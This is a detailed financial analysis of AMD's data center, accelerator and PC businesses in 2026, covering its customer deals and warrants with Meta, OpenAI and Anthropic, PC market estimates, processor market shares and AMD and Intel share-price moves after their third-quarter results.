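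Venice is the sixth generation of EPYC. Its largest version has 256 cores, the parts of a processor that each run their own instructions, compared with 192 in the largest version of the previous generation, Turin. AMD began selling Venice in the third quarter, and computer makers plan to release their first Venice servers in the fourth. Cloud companies are installing the chips now but don't plan to rent them out until early 2027. Kovar reports that computer makers have committed to more than 240 Venice server designs, 20 percent more than for Turin. These commitments are a sign of interest, but they aren't orders for a particular number of chips.

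Helion is a rack built around Venice. Its all-CPU version holds up to 144 of the processors, eight times as many as a Helios rack, and another version includes Instinct accelerators. AMD supplies the design to computer makers, which build the rack and expect to ship the first ones in the fourth quarter. The similar names have caused confusion. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, writes that Meta is running Helion racks, but AMD's announcement with Meta concerned Helios.

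### Why AI agents need CPUs

When a chatbot answers a question, accelerators do nearly all of the computing. When an agent books a trip, the AI model chooses each step on an accelerator, but ordinary software running on a CPU opens the web page, fills in the form or searches the mailbox. The agent also needs somewhere to keep its browser and files while it works, even after the user has closed the app. A company running agents for millions of users therefore needs many CPU cores as well as accelerators.

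Su's main example is Meta's Muse, an agent that can operate websites, handle email and book travel. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up within about six weeks of its September launch, and about a quarter of them use it daily, according to 孙 (2026) in *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试*. EPYC processors run the computing environments behind Muse, according to 杨 (2026) in *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作*.

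Su told analysts that agents increase demand for both CPUs and GPUs. Wheatley attributes the CPU demand to agents running much more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs, but this is misleading because the model that directs an agent still needs accelerators such as GPUs.

Demand per user could also fall. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the amount of computing Muse needs is one reason the company has not launched it worldwide. Meta expects to cut the computing cost of each unit of service to less than a tenth of its current level within a year. If it succeeds, it could serve ten times as many people with the same machines. Cheaper agents might attract enough new users to make up for the lower demand per user. This uncertainty matters much more for 2027 than for the fourth quarter, since Meta must already have ordered most of the servers it will receive by 26 December.

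### What the customers have confirmed

On the November earnings call, Su said that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online and were running their latest models on them, but the customers' own evidence is uneven.

It is strongest for Meta. According to AMD's securities filing, Meta made a binding commitment in February to buy the first gigawatt of accelerators under its agreement with AMD. The industry measures large AI deployments by the power they need, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Dina reports that Meta said in late October that its Helios racks were running. An earlier article, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026), attributes the phrase "now running at Meta" to Su. According to 杨, AMD announced that the racks were installed and in testing. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사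 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) likewise cites a Reuters report that Meta was testing its first systems. Racks can run while engineers test them, so these accounts don't conflict, but they don't show that Meta was using Helios to serve the public.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced its agreement to deploy six gigawatts of AMD accelerators, according to CRN's *AMD Notes ‘Sharp’ Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs*. AMD said this July that OpenAI expected to start bringing Helios online in the fourth quarter of 2026 and to speed up deployment throughout 2027.

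Anthropic has agreed to deploy up to two gigawatts, but deployment of the first gigawatt begins in the first half of 2027, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic and deploying 2 gigawatts*. The racks that Su says Anthropic is already using are probably a small early batch. Su also said that one Anthropic engineer, working with the company's model Claude, got its latest model running on an older AMD rack in a weekend. If this is typical, customers can move to AMD's chips without rewriting much software, but it is only one example, and AMD chose it.

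The evidence for expected growth in sales to Microsoft and Oracle comes mainly from AMD's own statements. AMD announced on 20 July that Microsoft would install Helios in its Azure cloud data centers, according to 郑 (2026), in *AMD将向Anthropic投资至多50亿美元，双方签订AI芯片供应协议*. Oracle was already buying an earlier generation of Instinct accelerators in 2025.

Su's statement that shipments have begun is fairly strong evidence, because investors can sue over false statements of fact. AMD's forecasts are weaker evidence, because US law gives much more protection to forecasts that a company labels as forward-looking, and an honest forecast can still be wrong. AMD has also met its recent targets. Su said in November 2025 that Venice and Helios would arrive in 2026, and AMD (2026) said in February that production shipments of the new accelerators would start in the second half of the year. But outsiders cannot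 work out from AMD's statements how many racks each named customer will receive by 26 December, and the fourth-quarter forecast depends on that number.

### Whether AMD can get enough parts

An analyst asked Su on the earnings call whether demand would exceed supply even if AMD could get more components. She responded by describing how AMD plans deliveries with its customers and suppliers. 东方财富网's summary of the call states more directly that demand exceeds supply. It says supply is limited by wafers, substrates, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an accelerator's processor.

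Wheatley, by contrast, reports that AMD does not have Intel's supply problems. Su visited Taiwan in October to meet TSMC and other suppliers, and said afterward that AMD would substantially increase its supply in the coming year. On the call she said the company had secured the main components it needed. Both accounts can be true, because AMD may have enough parts to meet its own forecast even if its customers would buy more.

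AMD's accounts give firmer evidence. At the end of March, AMD had $25.7 billion of purchase commitments that it could not cancel without significant penalties, of which $18.3 billion was due before the end of 2026. If AMD meets its fourth-quarter forecast, the direct cost of everything it sells from April to December will be a little under $19 billion. The two amounts are not exactly comparable, because the commitments include some cloud computing and software licenses, and AMD has added about $3.5 billion to its inventory since March. Even so, by the end of March, more than seven months before it published the forecast, AMD had evidently arranged to buy a large part of what it needed.

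If customers want more than AMD can supply, a lack of orders is unlikely to make it miss its $17 billion forecast. Late or faulty parts are a bigger danger, since a shortage of any one component can delay a whole Helios rack.

### AMD's outlook for 2027

Su expects Data Center revenue in 2026 to be more than double the $16.6 billion of 2025. The segment brought in about $21 billion in the first nine months, so it needs more than $12.2 billion in the fourth quarter to meet that forecast. AMD's $17 billion forecast for the whole company implies almost exactly that amount if its other businesses stay level. The two forecasts are consistent, but they presumably come from the same internal plan, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

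Su expects total revenue to grow by more than 80 percent in 2027. From this year's expected $52 billion, 80 percent growth would bring AMD's revenue to about $94 billion, or $23.5 billion in an average quarter. Su expects revenue from server CPUs to about double and revenue from data center AI to grow faster still. She also expects data centers to supply more than 80 percent of AMD's revenue, which at $94 billion would leave less than about $19 billion for everything else. AMD's other businesses will bring in about that much this year, so the outlook implies little or no growth in them, which fits AMD's forecast that the PC market will shrink.

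In August, AMD expected server CPU revenue to grow by more than 70 percent in 2027. Three months later it expected growth of about 100 percent, because customers had expanded their plans and AMD had obtained more supply. The forecast could also fall quickly if a few customers changed their minds. AMD also plans to introduce its next accelerators, the MI500 series, in 2027, so it would have to bring another new product into volume production that year.

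Another analyst asked whether customers would have the money and land for the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments expected in 2027. Su said AMD had planned the increase with its customers, knew which data centers the accelerators would go to, and could see whether the land, power and buildings would be ready.

Three gigawatts would be enough to meet the 2027 outlook. AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, has put revenue from the Meta agreement at "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". 郑 reports that the agreement's full six gigawatts could be worth more than $100 billion, or about $17 billion per gigawatt. At that price, three gigawatts would bring in about $51 billion. If server CPUs supply half of this year's Data Center revenue and then double, they would bring in about $33 billion more, for a total of $84 billion. AMD needs only about $75 billion from data centers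 to meet its outlook, so it could fall half a gigawatt short and still meet it.

AMD's fourth-quarter forecast depends on far less equipment. For data center AI revenue to overtake server CPU revenue, as AMD expects, it has to rise by at least about $1.8 billion a quarter. At the same price per gigawatt, that is about a tenth of a gigawatt of additional equipment. Doubts about whether AMD's customers can find power and financing for 3 gigawatts are reasonable, but they have little bearing on whether AMD passes Intel this quarter.

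### The money and shares AMD gives its customers

Three of AMD's largest AI customers have received, or will receive, shares or money from AMD.

| Customer | AMD accelerators to be deployed | Start of deployment | What AMD provides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Meta | Up to 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, and $1 billion for new Meta shares |
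| Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts | First half of 2027 | Up to $5 billion for a stake in Anthropic |

When AMD invests in Meta or Anthropic, it pays cash for shares that it can later sell at a profit or a loss. A warrant instead lets the customer buy AMD shares for almost nothing if the customer buys enough accelerators and meets the other conditions.

The $6 billion of possible investments equals about half of the $12.3 billion AMD had in cash and short-term investments at the end of March. The $1 billion is about 1% of the $97.5 billion Meta plans to raise by selling shares, which includes $3 billion from Nvidia. 孙 reports that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion this year and that its free cash flow in the third quarter was negative $2.1 billion.

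### How Meta's warrant works

Meta's warrant lets it buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, or $1.6 million in all, until 23 February 2031. Meta earns the right to the shares in batches, as they vest. The first batch vests when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt of accelerators, and the rest vest as Meta's purchases approach six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach set levels, the highest being $600. Even after a batch vests, Meta must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can buy the shares.

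AMD's share price had passed $600 by early October, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. The price alone did not entitle Meta to the whole warrant, because Meta had not bought close to six gigawatts.

Issuing the new shares would leave AMD's other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares in April. If Meta received all 160 million of its new shares, it would own about 8.9 percent of AMD, and an existing 1 percent stake would shrink to 0.91 percent. If OpenAI also received its full allotment, that stake would shrink to 0.84 percent. With Meta's shares included, AMD's non-GAAP earnings in the third quarter would have been about $1.91 a share instead of $2.09.

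The warrant's dollar cost depends on AMD's share price. When AMD announced the warrant, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, valued it at about $30 billion, or roughly $188 a share. *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (Scott, 2026) put its value at about $72.6 billion by late November. At $600 a share it would be worth $96 billion, but investors' existing shares would have gained about $670 billion since February. The warrant would be expensive for those investors only if most of that gain would have happened without it.

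US accounting rules generally treat shares that a company gives to a customer as a discount. The seller estimates their value on the day it grants them and subtracts it from revenue as the customer takes delivery. Suppose each of Meta's six gigawatts earns it an equal number of shares, about 27 million, worth about $5 billion at $188 a share. If Meta pays $17 billion for a gigawatt of equipment, AMD would record $12 billion of revenue. The actual deduction is probably smaller, because the estimate has to allow for the chance that AMD's share price never reaches the required levels.

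A later rise in AMD's share price doesn't increase that deduction. AMD said in its first-quarter report that it would record both warrants as liabilities until they met certain conditions, so later changes in their value, like the $1.097 billion change in the third quarter, are separate from revenue. Neither warrant had affected AMD's accounts by the end of March because none of the shares had vested.

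The warrants reduce the revenue AMD records on each accelerator it sells to Meta or OpenAI. In this example, selling a tenth of a gigawatt to Meta would reduce that revenue by up to $0.5 billion, a third of AMD's expected lead over Intel. AMD's $17 billion forecast should already account for the discount, because it is for reported revenue.

### Whether AMD is paying for its own sales

Arya raised the main objection on AMD's February call about the Meta agreement. He estimated that AMD was giving up about $30 billion of stock for $30 billion to $35 billion of net income, which he called an "even swap". He asked why AMD had to give away so much if its product was good, and whether every other customer would now want the same deal. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, asked whether Meta would have signed without terms like OpenAI's.

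Su replied that the agreement would add considerably to AMD's earnings and that the two companies would develop hardware and software together, which would help AMD sell to other customers. She said few customers buy on this scale, so AMD would not offer every buyer a warrant. Hu described the warrant as performance-based, since Meta gets nothing unless it buys the accelerators. She said the agreement would increase non-GAAP earnings per share, but that measure leaves out changes in the warrant's value, so it does not show the full cost.

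Su somewhat weakened her case when she told Arcuri that AMD and its new accelerators would have done well without the agreement. If Meta would have bought many of them anyway, AMD is giving a discount on sales it would have made at full price. But Meta's commitment to a full gigawatt let AMD order parts early with less risk, and other customers may have been more willing to try Helios because Meta had chosen it.

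If AMD invests $5 billion in cash in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Helios racks, AMD reports $5 billion of revenue although no new money has come in from outside. Unlike the warrants, an investment at a fair price does not reduce revenue, because AMD gets shares of equal value. At $17 billion a gigawatt, the $5 billion would cover about 15 percent of Anthropic's two gigawatts, and Anthropic would have to find the rest elsewhere. A slump in AI could also reduce AMD's sales and the value of its stake at the same time.

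Little of this money can affect the fourth quarter. Anthropic's main deployment does not begin until 2027. AMD's $1 billion investment in Meta is two-thirds of AMD's expected revenue lead over Intel. But Meta hardly needed that money to pay for its racks, since its capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone.

The warrants are unlikely to provide any cash this quarter either. If AMD meets its forecast and server CPU sales don't fall, its data center AI revenue for the second half of 2026 will be at most about $12 billion. That corresponds to less than three-quarters of a gigawatt across all customers. At that rate, Meta could not reach its first gigawatt by 26 December, so it could not sell AMD shares to pay for accelerators.

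The warrants may still have helped AMD this quarter by winning it orders. Meta agreed to buy its first gigawatt when it received its warrant, and AMD expected to begin deliveries in the second half of this year. Some of the revenue that puts AMD ahead of Intel could come from sales that AMD won by promising customers a stake in the company.

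## Independent estimates of PC and server chip sales

AMD and Intel both attribute weak PC sales to expensive memory and strong server sales to AI. Independent estimates of PC and processor shipments from market research firms offer a partial check on both explanations.

### How far PC shipments fell

Estimates of the fall in PC shipments in the third quarter of 2026 range from 20.1 to 22.4 percent from a year earlier. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) gives the lowest estimate. The highest is Gartner's, reported by the Indian news agency IANS in *Global PC shipments declines 22.4 pc to 55.4 million units in Q3* (2026). The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports Omdia's estimate in *Omdia：三季度全球PC出货量下滑21%* (2026), and Kang's *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives Counterpoint's. The table shows shipments in millions, with year-earlier totals calculated from the percentages.

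| Firm | Q3 2026 | Q3 2025 | Change | Forecast for Q4, from a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDC | 62.7 | 78.5 | −20.1% | |
| Omdia | 58.1 | 73.7 | −21.2% | −24% |
| Counterpoint | | | −21% | −27% |
| Gartner | 55.4 | 71.4 | −22.4% | |

The firms disagree more about the size of the market than about its decline. IDC's total is 13 percent higher than Gartner's, probably in part because Gartner has traditionally left out Chromebooks, inexpensive laptops that run Google's software.

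None of these totals shows how many PCs people bought. Gartner counts PCs sold into distribution channels, according to a note to a table that Evertiq reprinted in 2024. Omdia's *US PC Shipments See 1 Annual Drop for a Second Consecutive Quarter* likewise labels its figures as sell-in. Changes in distributors' stocks can distort such figures. Gartner (2026) reported 4 percent growth in the first quarter of 2026 but called it "artificially inflated", because PC makers and distributors were stocking up before prices rose. Purchases by final buyers probably fell by less than a fifth in the third quarter, because distributors were then selling PCs they already had.

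The estimates are also preliminary. IDC's July release, *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026), put second-quarter shipments at 68.2 million, down 4.9 percent. By October, IDC had revised the decline to 3.8 percent, and its third-quarter figures imply second-quarter shipments of about 69 million. Gartner (2025) first counted just over 69 million PCs for the third quarter of 2025, but its latest figures imply 71.4 million. The 22.4 percent fall in those latest figures would be about 20 percent if measured from the first count, so differences of a point or two between firms mean little.

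### From memory prices to processor orders

Memory makers can't add factories quickly enough to supply both AI data centers and PC makers. Gartner estimates that the cost of DRAM, a PC's working memory, rose about fivefold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Omdia estimates that memory and storage have risen from about 15 percent of a PC's cost to nearly 40 percent.

Suppose the parts for a laptop used to cost $500, including $75 for memory and storage. If the price of memory and storage quadruples to $300 and other prices stay the same, the total rises 45 percent to $725. Memory and storage then make up 41 percent of the total.

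PC makers have passed much of their higher costs on to buyers. By July, comparable PCs cost 20 to 40 percent more than a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *global pc market hit by rising costs and delayed demand* (2026). Omdia says repeated price increases still have not covered the higher costs. Makers have also put scarce parts into more expensive models, which leaves fewer cheap PCs for people who might replace an old one. Gartner found that businesses were concentrating on particular purchases, such as workstations, instead of replacing PCs across the company.

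At first, sales rose because distributors ordered early, ahead of expected price increases. This may be one reason Intel beat its second-quarter forecast by so much. According to Omdia, PC makers began cutting production in the third quarter while distributors were still working through their stock.

Orders for processors can fall much faster than sales of PCs. If shoppers who bought 100 PCs a quarter now buy 90, and stores also want to reduce their stock by 10, the stores order only 80. A PC maker with 10 spare processors then orders only 70. The chipmaker's sales have fallen by 30 percent, although shoppers cut their purchases by only 10 percent.

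Something like this is probably happening to Intel. Omdia's figures imply that PC shipments fell about 22 percent over the year, excluding Apple, which uses its own processors. AMD's and Intel's combined PC revenue fell only about 2 percent, from $11.3 billion to $11.0 billion. Higher prices per processor could explain some of the difference, but PC makers may also have bought more processors than they used.

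Intel expects its PC revenue to fall 20 percent between the third and fourth quarters. Omdia and Counterpoint compare the fourth quarter with a year earlier, so their forecasts are not directly comparable with Intel's. If the market was about the same size in the last two quarters of 2025, their forecasts imply falls of only about 4 and 8 percent from the third quarter to the fourth. These smaller falls are further evidence that computer makers are using up processors they already have.

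IDC and Gartner disagree about how much inventory matters. IDC emphasizes early buying, while Gartner attributes the third-quarter decline to high prices and scarce parts rather than excess inventory. Distributors could clear excess inventory in a few quarters, but prices could stay high for as long as memory is scarce. Both causes are probably at work, because Gartner's account of the first quarter is evidence that inventory did build up.

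### What they expect in 2027

Intel expects the PC market to shrink by 12 percent in 2026 and then by another 10 percent, and it expects the slowdown to last through at least the first half of 2027. Kovar reports that Lisa Su said AMD was planning for a double-digit percentage fall in PC unit shipments in 2027, and she expects AMD to do better than the market. Omdia forecasts a smaller decline of 7 percent.

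The estimates for 2026 support Intel's figure of a 12 percent decline. Combining Gartner's 4 percent growth in the first quarter, IDC's 3.8 percent fall in the second, and Omdia's figures for the second half gives a decline of about 12 percent for the year. In March, Ubrani and Reith (2026) reported that IDC expected a decline of 11.3 percent.

The forecasts for 2027 are also closer than they look. Omdia's forecast implies about 56 million PCs in the fourth quarter of 2026, again assuming a level market in late 2025. If shipments stayed at that level throughout 2027, the annual total would be roughly 9 percent lower than in 2026, because early 2026 was so strong. The 7 percent fall that Omdia forecasts would therefore require a slight recovery from the fourth quarter, while a 10 percent fall would require shipments to drop slightly further.

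Memory supply gives little reason to expect a quick recovery. Ubrani and Reith expected the shortage to last well into 2027, and prices to ease somewhat from 2028 without returning to 2025 levels. In October, IDC added that a worsening economy could further reduce demand. AMD's double-digit figure is a planning assumption, and a company worried about unsold chips has reason to plan cautiously.

### Processor shares

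Mercury Research estimates that Intel accounted for 66.1 percent of the x86 processors that it and AMD shipped in the third quarter, according to Lilly (2026) in *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*. AMD shipped the remaining 33.9 percent or so, about half as many as Intel, yet it is close to passing Intel in revenue.

| Share of units shipped | Quarter | AMD | Intel |
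| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All x86 processors | Q3 2025 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| All x86 processors | Q2 2026 | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| All x86 processors | Q3 2026 | 33.9% | 66.1% |
| PC processors | Q2 2026 | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Server processors | Q3 2026 | 35.5% | 64.5% |

The PC shares are from TechSpot's *AMD now ships more than 30% of x86 PC CPUs* (2026). Amir (2026) reports in *Intel claims CPU top spot for the first time* that Intel took about five percentage points of the desktop market from AMD in the third quarter. The headline is misleading because Intel never lost first place. Its overall share rose for the first time since the second quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*. AMD set records in notebook and server processors.

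The total for all x86 processors evidently includes more than PCs and servers. In the second quarter, AMD's 34.1 percent of the total was well above its 30.3 percent of PC processors, and servers are too small a part of the market to explain the gap. It probably comes from game consoles and embedded products, where AMD sells many chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* that Intel's share of PC and server processors first fell below 70 percent in the second quarter of 2026, although its share of all x86 processors was already 69.1 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Console and embedded chips would also explain that difference.

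A drop in console sales reduces AMD's overall share even if Intel wins no customers. AMD's gaming revenue fell 40 percent over the year to the third quarter, so Intel's 0.2-point gain since the second quarter is weak evidence of a comeback.

Unit shares count a cheap laptop processor the same as a 256-core EPYC, which sells for many times as much. Revenue shares reflect that difference in price, and the companies' accounts allow a rough estimate for server chips in the third quarter. AMD's server CPUs brought in at least about $4.3 billion, compared with $7.3 billion for Intel's whole data center segment. That gives AMD at least 37 percent of their combined revenue, slightly more than its 35.5 percent of units. The true figure is probably higher, because Intel's $7.3 billion includes custom chips that aren't Xeons.

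In PCs, AMD had 27 percent of the two companies' combined revenue, or 29 percent excluding Intel's estimated sales of chips for edge devices. Both figures are close to AMD's 30.3 percent share of units in the previous quarter. AMD therefore seems to earn more than Intel from each server processor and about the same from each PC processor.

These shares leave out processors based on Arm, a rival set of machine instructions. Apple uses Arm in its PCs, and several cloud companies use it in server chips they design themselves. AMD's share of all server CPUs is therefore lower than 35.5 percent, and AMD and Intel could both lose business to Arm chips without any change in their x86 shares.

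### How much of AMD's growth came from Intel

Tom's Hardware reports that shipments of x86 server processors rose 20 percent over the year, so Intel's 64.5 percent share is equal in units to 77 percent of the year-earlier market. AMD had more than a quarter of server shipments in 2025, which left Intel with less than 75 percent. Intel must therefore have shipped more server processors than a year earlier, even though it lost share.

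Revenue grew much faster than shipments. If AMD's server CPU revenue doubled to $4.3 billion, the combined revenue of that business and Intel's data center segment rose 86 percent, from about $6.2 billion to $11.6 billion. Revenue per processor would then have risen about 55 percent. Intel's custom chips account for some of this increase, and the rest must come from higher prices or a shift to more powerful models. AI demand is helping both companies, but if the shortage has pushed up prices, server revenue could fall once supply improves, even if customers buy as many processors.

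One way to separate AMD's gains from Intel's losses is to estimate what AMD would have sold if its share of the two companies' combined revenue had stayed the same. In servers, it would have sold about $4.0 billion, so about $0.3 billion of its revenue came from a higher share. That gain would be about $0.6 billion if AMD's server CPU revenue was really $4.8 billion. In PCs, where combined revenue shrank slightly, a constant share would have given AMD $2.7 billion instead of $2.9 billion.

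By this estimate, AMD gained about $0.6 billion to $0.9 billion at Intel's expense, which is 14 to 22 percent of AMD's $4.1 billion revenue growth. Most of the rest came from a larger server CPU market and from accelerators, where AMD's main competitor is Nvidia. Some of AMD's server gains from Intel may be temporary, since Intel couldn't make enough Xeons to meet demand.

### Why the PC slump matters more to Intel

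Intel gets about half of its revenue from PCs, and AMD gets less than a quarter. Data centers supplied 64 percent of AMD's revenue in the third quarter, up from 47 percent a year earlier, according to Kovar.

The PC slump could account for about two-thirds of AMD's expected fourth-quarter lead over Intel. Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, said both companies had indicated that sales of PC processors would fall by more than 20 percent that quarter. If Intel's PC revenue stayed at its third-quarter level instead of falling by a fifth, the midpoint of its forecast would rise from $15.5 billion to about $17.1 billion. If AMD's forecast assumes a 20 percent fall in PC revenue, it would rise from $17 billion to about $17.6 billion without that fall. AMD would then lead by about $0.5 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

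The same imbalance will affect comparisons in 2027. After a 20 percent fall in the fourth quarter, each further 10 percent drop in PC revenue would reduce Intel's quarterly revenue by about $650 million and AMD's by about $240 million. A recovery of the same size would narrow AMD's lead by about $400 million a quarter, if Intel could supply the extra processors.

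## Share prices and analysts' responses

Intel forecasts that the PC slump will hurt its fourth quarter more than analysts expected. Before Intel reported on 29 October, analysts expected revenue of about $17 billion from Intel and $16.2 billion from AMD, which would have left Intel $0.8 billion ahead. At the midpoints of the companies' own forecasts, AMD leads by $1.5 billion. Intel's lower forecast accounts for $1.5 billion of that $2.3 billion change, or about two-thirds, and AMD's higher forecast accounts for the other $0.8 billion.

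Investors could also expect AMD to take the lead before it announced its forecast. From 29 October, they knew that the top of Intel's forecast range was $16 billion. Analysts already estimated AMD's fourth-quarter revenue at about $16.1 billion to $16.3 billion, according to *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 智通财经. AMD's announcement on 3 November made the expected lead larger and more likely.

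### Whether AMD crushed expectations

AMD beat the consensus estimates comfortably on profit and on its fourth-quarter forecast, but only slightly on revenue, and it fell far short on free cash flow, so "crushing expectations" is an exaggeration. In the table, amounts are in billions of dollars, except earnings per share. Operating income, earnings per share and gross margin are non-GAAP.

| | AMD | Consensus | Difference |
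| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third-quarter revenue | 13.38 | 13.09 | +2% |
| Data center revenue | 8.5 | 8.2 | +4% |
| PC chip revenue | 2.9 | 3.0 | −2% |
| Operating income | 3.92 | 3.68 | +7% |
| Earnings per share | $2.09 | $1.95 | +7% |
| Free cash flow | 0.55 | 1.97 | −72% |
| Fourth-quarter revenue forecast | 17.0 | 16.2 | +5% |
| Fourth-quarter gross margin forecast | 55% | 55.3% | −0.3 points |

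The estimates for total revenue are LSEG's, and Dina cites them. Those for data center revenue, PC revenue and earnings per share are from FactSet, another data company, according to MarketWatch's *Here's why AMD's stock is rising* (2026). 智通财经 gives the estimates for operating income and free cash flow, and 杨 (2026) gives the one for gross margin in *AMD盘后涨近7%，Q3财报及业绩展望均超预期*.

FactSet's average estimate for third-quarter revenue was $13.1 billion, and a third compiler, FiscalAI, had $13.10 billion, according to Kearing (2026), in *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Releases Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.14 EPS*. FactSet's average estimate for the fourth quarter was $16.3 billion, which would put AMD's forecast 4 percent above expectations instead of 5 percent.

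AMD's third-quarter revenue beat the consensus by 2 percent, about what one would have expected from its record. The company had exceeded the midpoint of its own forecast by at least 3 percent in each of the six previous quarters, and the consensus was less than 1 percent above the midpoint of its third-quarter forecast.

AMD's forecast gross margin is 0.3 percentage points below analysts' estimates, a shortfall worth only about $50 million on $17 billion of revenue. Because AMD expects more revenue than analysts did, its forecast still implies about $0.4 billion more gross profit than they estimated.

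Free cash flow missed expectations by much more, at $554 million against a forecast of $1.97 billion. Analysts had predicted AMD's capital spending almost exactly ($647 million, compared with the actual $648 million), so they must have overestimated the cash from its operations. AMD had put much of that cash into inventory.

AMD's forecast for 2027 was also only a little better than analysts expected. AMD predicted revenue growth of more than 80 percent, while the average of analysts' estimates from FactSet was about 77 percent. Since AMD would start from a higher 2026 total, its forecast implies roughly 4 percent more revenue in 2027 than analysts had assumed.

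### Intel's 29 percent fall

Reports give two different consensus estimates for Intel's fourth-quarter revenue, $17.07 billion and $15.61 billion. The higher figure is much closer to what analysts expected before Intel issued its forecast. *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (TechSpot, 2026) and *Intel Plunges 25% as Weak Outlook and PC Slump Overshadow Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) both put the estimate at about $17 billion, though neither says who compiled it.

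The $15.61 billion figure for analysts' expectations is probably an average calculated after analysts had cut their estimates to match Intel's forecast. The $15.5 billion midpoint of that forecast is less than 1 percent below it, too small a gap to be called a large miss. The midpoint is 9 percent below the higher figure of $17 billion. Intel's earnings forecast of $0.25 a share was 42 percent below the $0.43 that Moadel says analysts expected.

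Intel's shares closed at $92.07 on 29 October, shortly before the company reported. They fell 22 percent in after-hours trading, according to The Irish Times' *Intel shares fall 22% as weak sales outlook dents turnaround* (2026), and were down 25 percent before the market opened the next morning. They fell as much as 30.3 percent during the day and closed at $65.76, down 28.6 percent. Wheatley's statement that they fell more than 30 percent is true of the day's low but not of the close.

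Intel's shares had their worst day in 52 years, according to Yahoo Finance, whose closing prices go back to 1973 and show only one worse day, in July 1974. The fall erased about $140 billion of Intel's market value. TechSpot reports that Bank of America, D.A. Davidson, Seaport and Roth cut their ratings on the shares to neutral that day.

High expectations had left Intel's shares vulnerable to a large fall. Their price had nearly quadrupled between January and late June because investors expected AI agents to need far more CPUs. Intel's data center results supported that expectation, but investors had evidently paid too little attention to PCs.

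AMD's shares were down 10 percent before the market opened on 30 October, while Nvidia's were down 3 percent. Moadel attributes AMD's fall to Intel's warning about PCs, a market where Nvidia does little business. Investors were also worried about AI spending. The day before, Alphabet had lost about $500 billion of market value, its worst day ever, after reporting that spending on AI infrastructure had pushed its free cash flow to negative $9.07 billion.

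### AMD's shares since the results

AMD's shares were at $483.90 on 3 November, up 3.65 percent on the day, according to the prices published with StockStory's *AMD (NASDAQ:AMD) surprises with Q3 sales, stock soars* (2026). That was 25 percent below their record close four weeks earlier.

After AMD published its results that evening, reports of the rise in its share price ranged from 5 to 9 percent, partly because the price was still moving. It was up more than 9 percent at its peak, about 7 percent when 智通财经 and MarketWatch published their articles, and more than 5 percent in Wheatley's article later in the evening. Far fewer shares trade after hours than during the day, so a small number of buyers can move the price a long way before most investors have read the results.

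AMD's stock soared, as headlines reported, but lost most of the gain within a few hours. It closed at $488.78 on 4 November, about 1 percent higher than before the results. dpa-AFX's *KI-Boom heizt AMD-Wachstum weiter an* (2026) reported that the shares were falling at one point that day.

AMD's share price fell 17.3 percent to $404.40 on 5 November, according to *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Down 17.3%* (Lincoln, 2026). *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound* (Moadel, 2026) attributes the fall to investors' fear that the Democrats, who had done well in the midterm elections, would block data center projects. AMD itself had published nothing to cause it. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, fell 12 percent, its worst day since 2020. Intel fell 10 percent and Nvidia 9 percent. By then, Intel's shares had lost about 43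 percent in a week.

The table follows AMD's share price from its record to early December. The last two prices are estimates from reported daily changes.

| Date | AMD's share price | Compared with 3 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 October (record close) | $649.42 | +34% |
| 3 November | $483.90 | |
| 4 November | $488.78 | +1% |
| 5 November | $404.40 | −16% |
| 11 November | $552.90 | +14% |
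| 13 November | $535.83 | +11% |
| 24 November | $413.27 | −15% |
| 27 November | $418.68 | −13% |
| 3 December | about $490 | +1% |
| 4 December | about $450 | −7% |

AMD's shares recovered the whole loss within a week. Garza (2026), in *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Jumps 7.3%*, reports that the shares closed at $515.21 on 10 November and rose to $552.90 the next day. They recovered partly because of trouble at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after the board began investigating one of his relationships. Investors at first thought a weaker Nvidia would leave more business for AMD.

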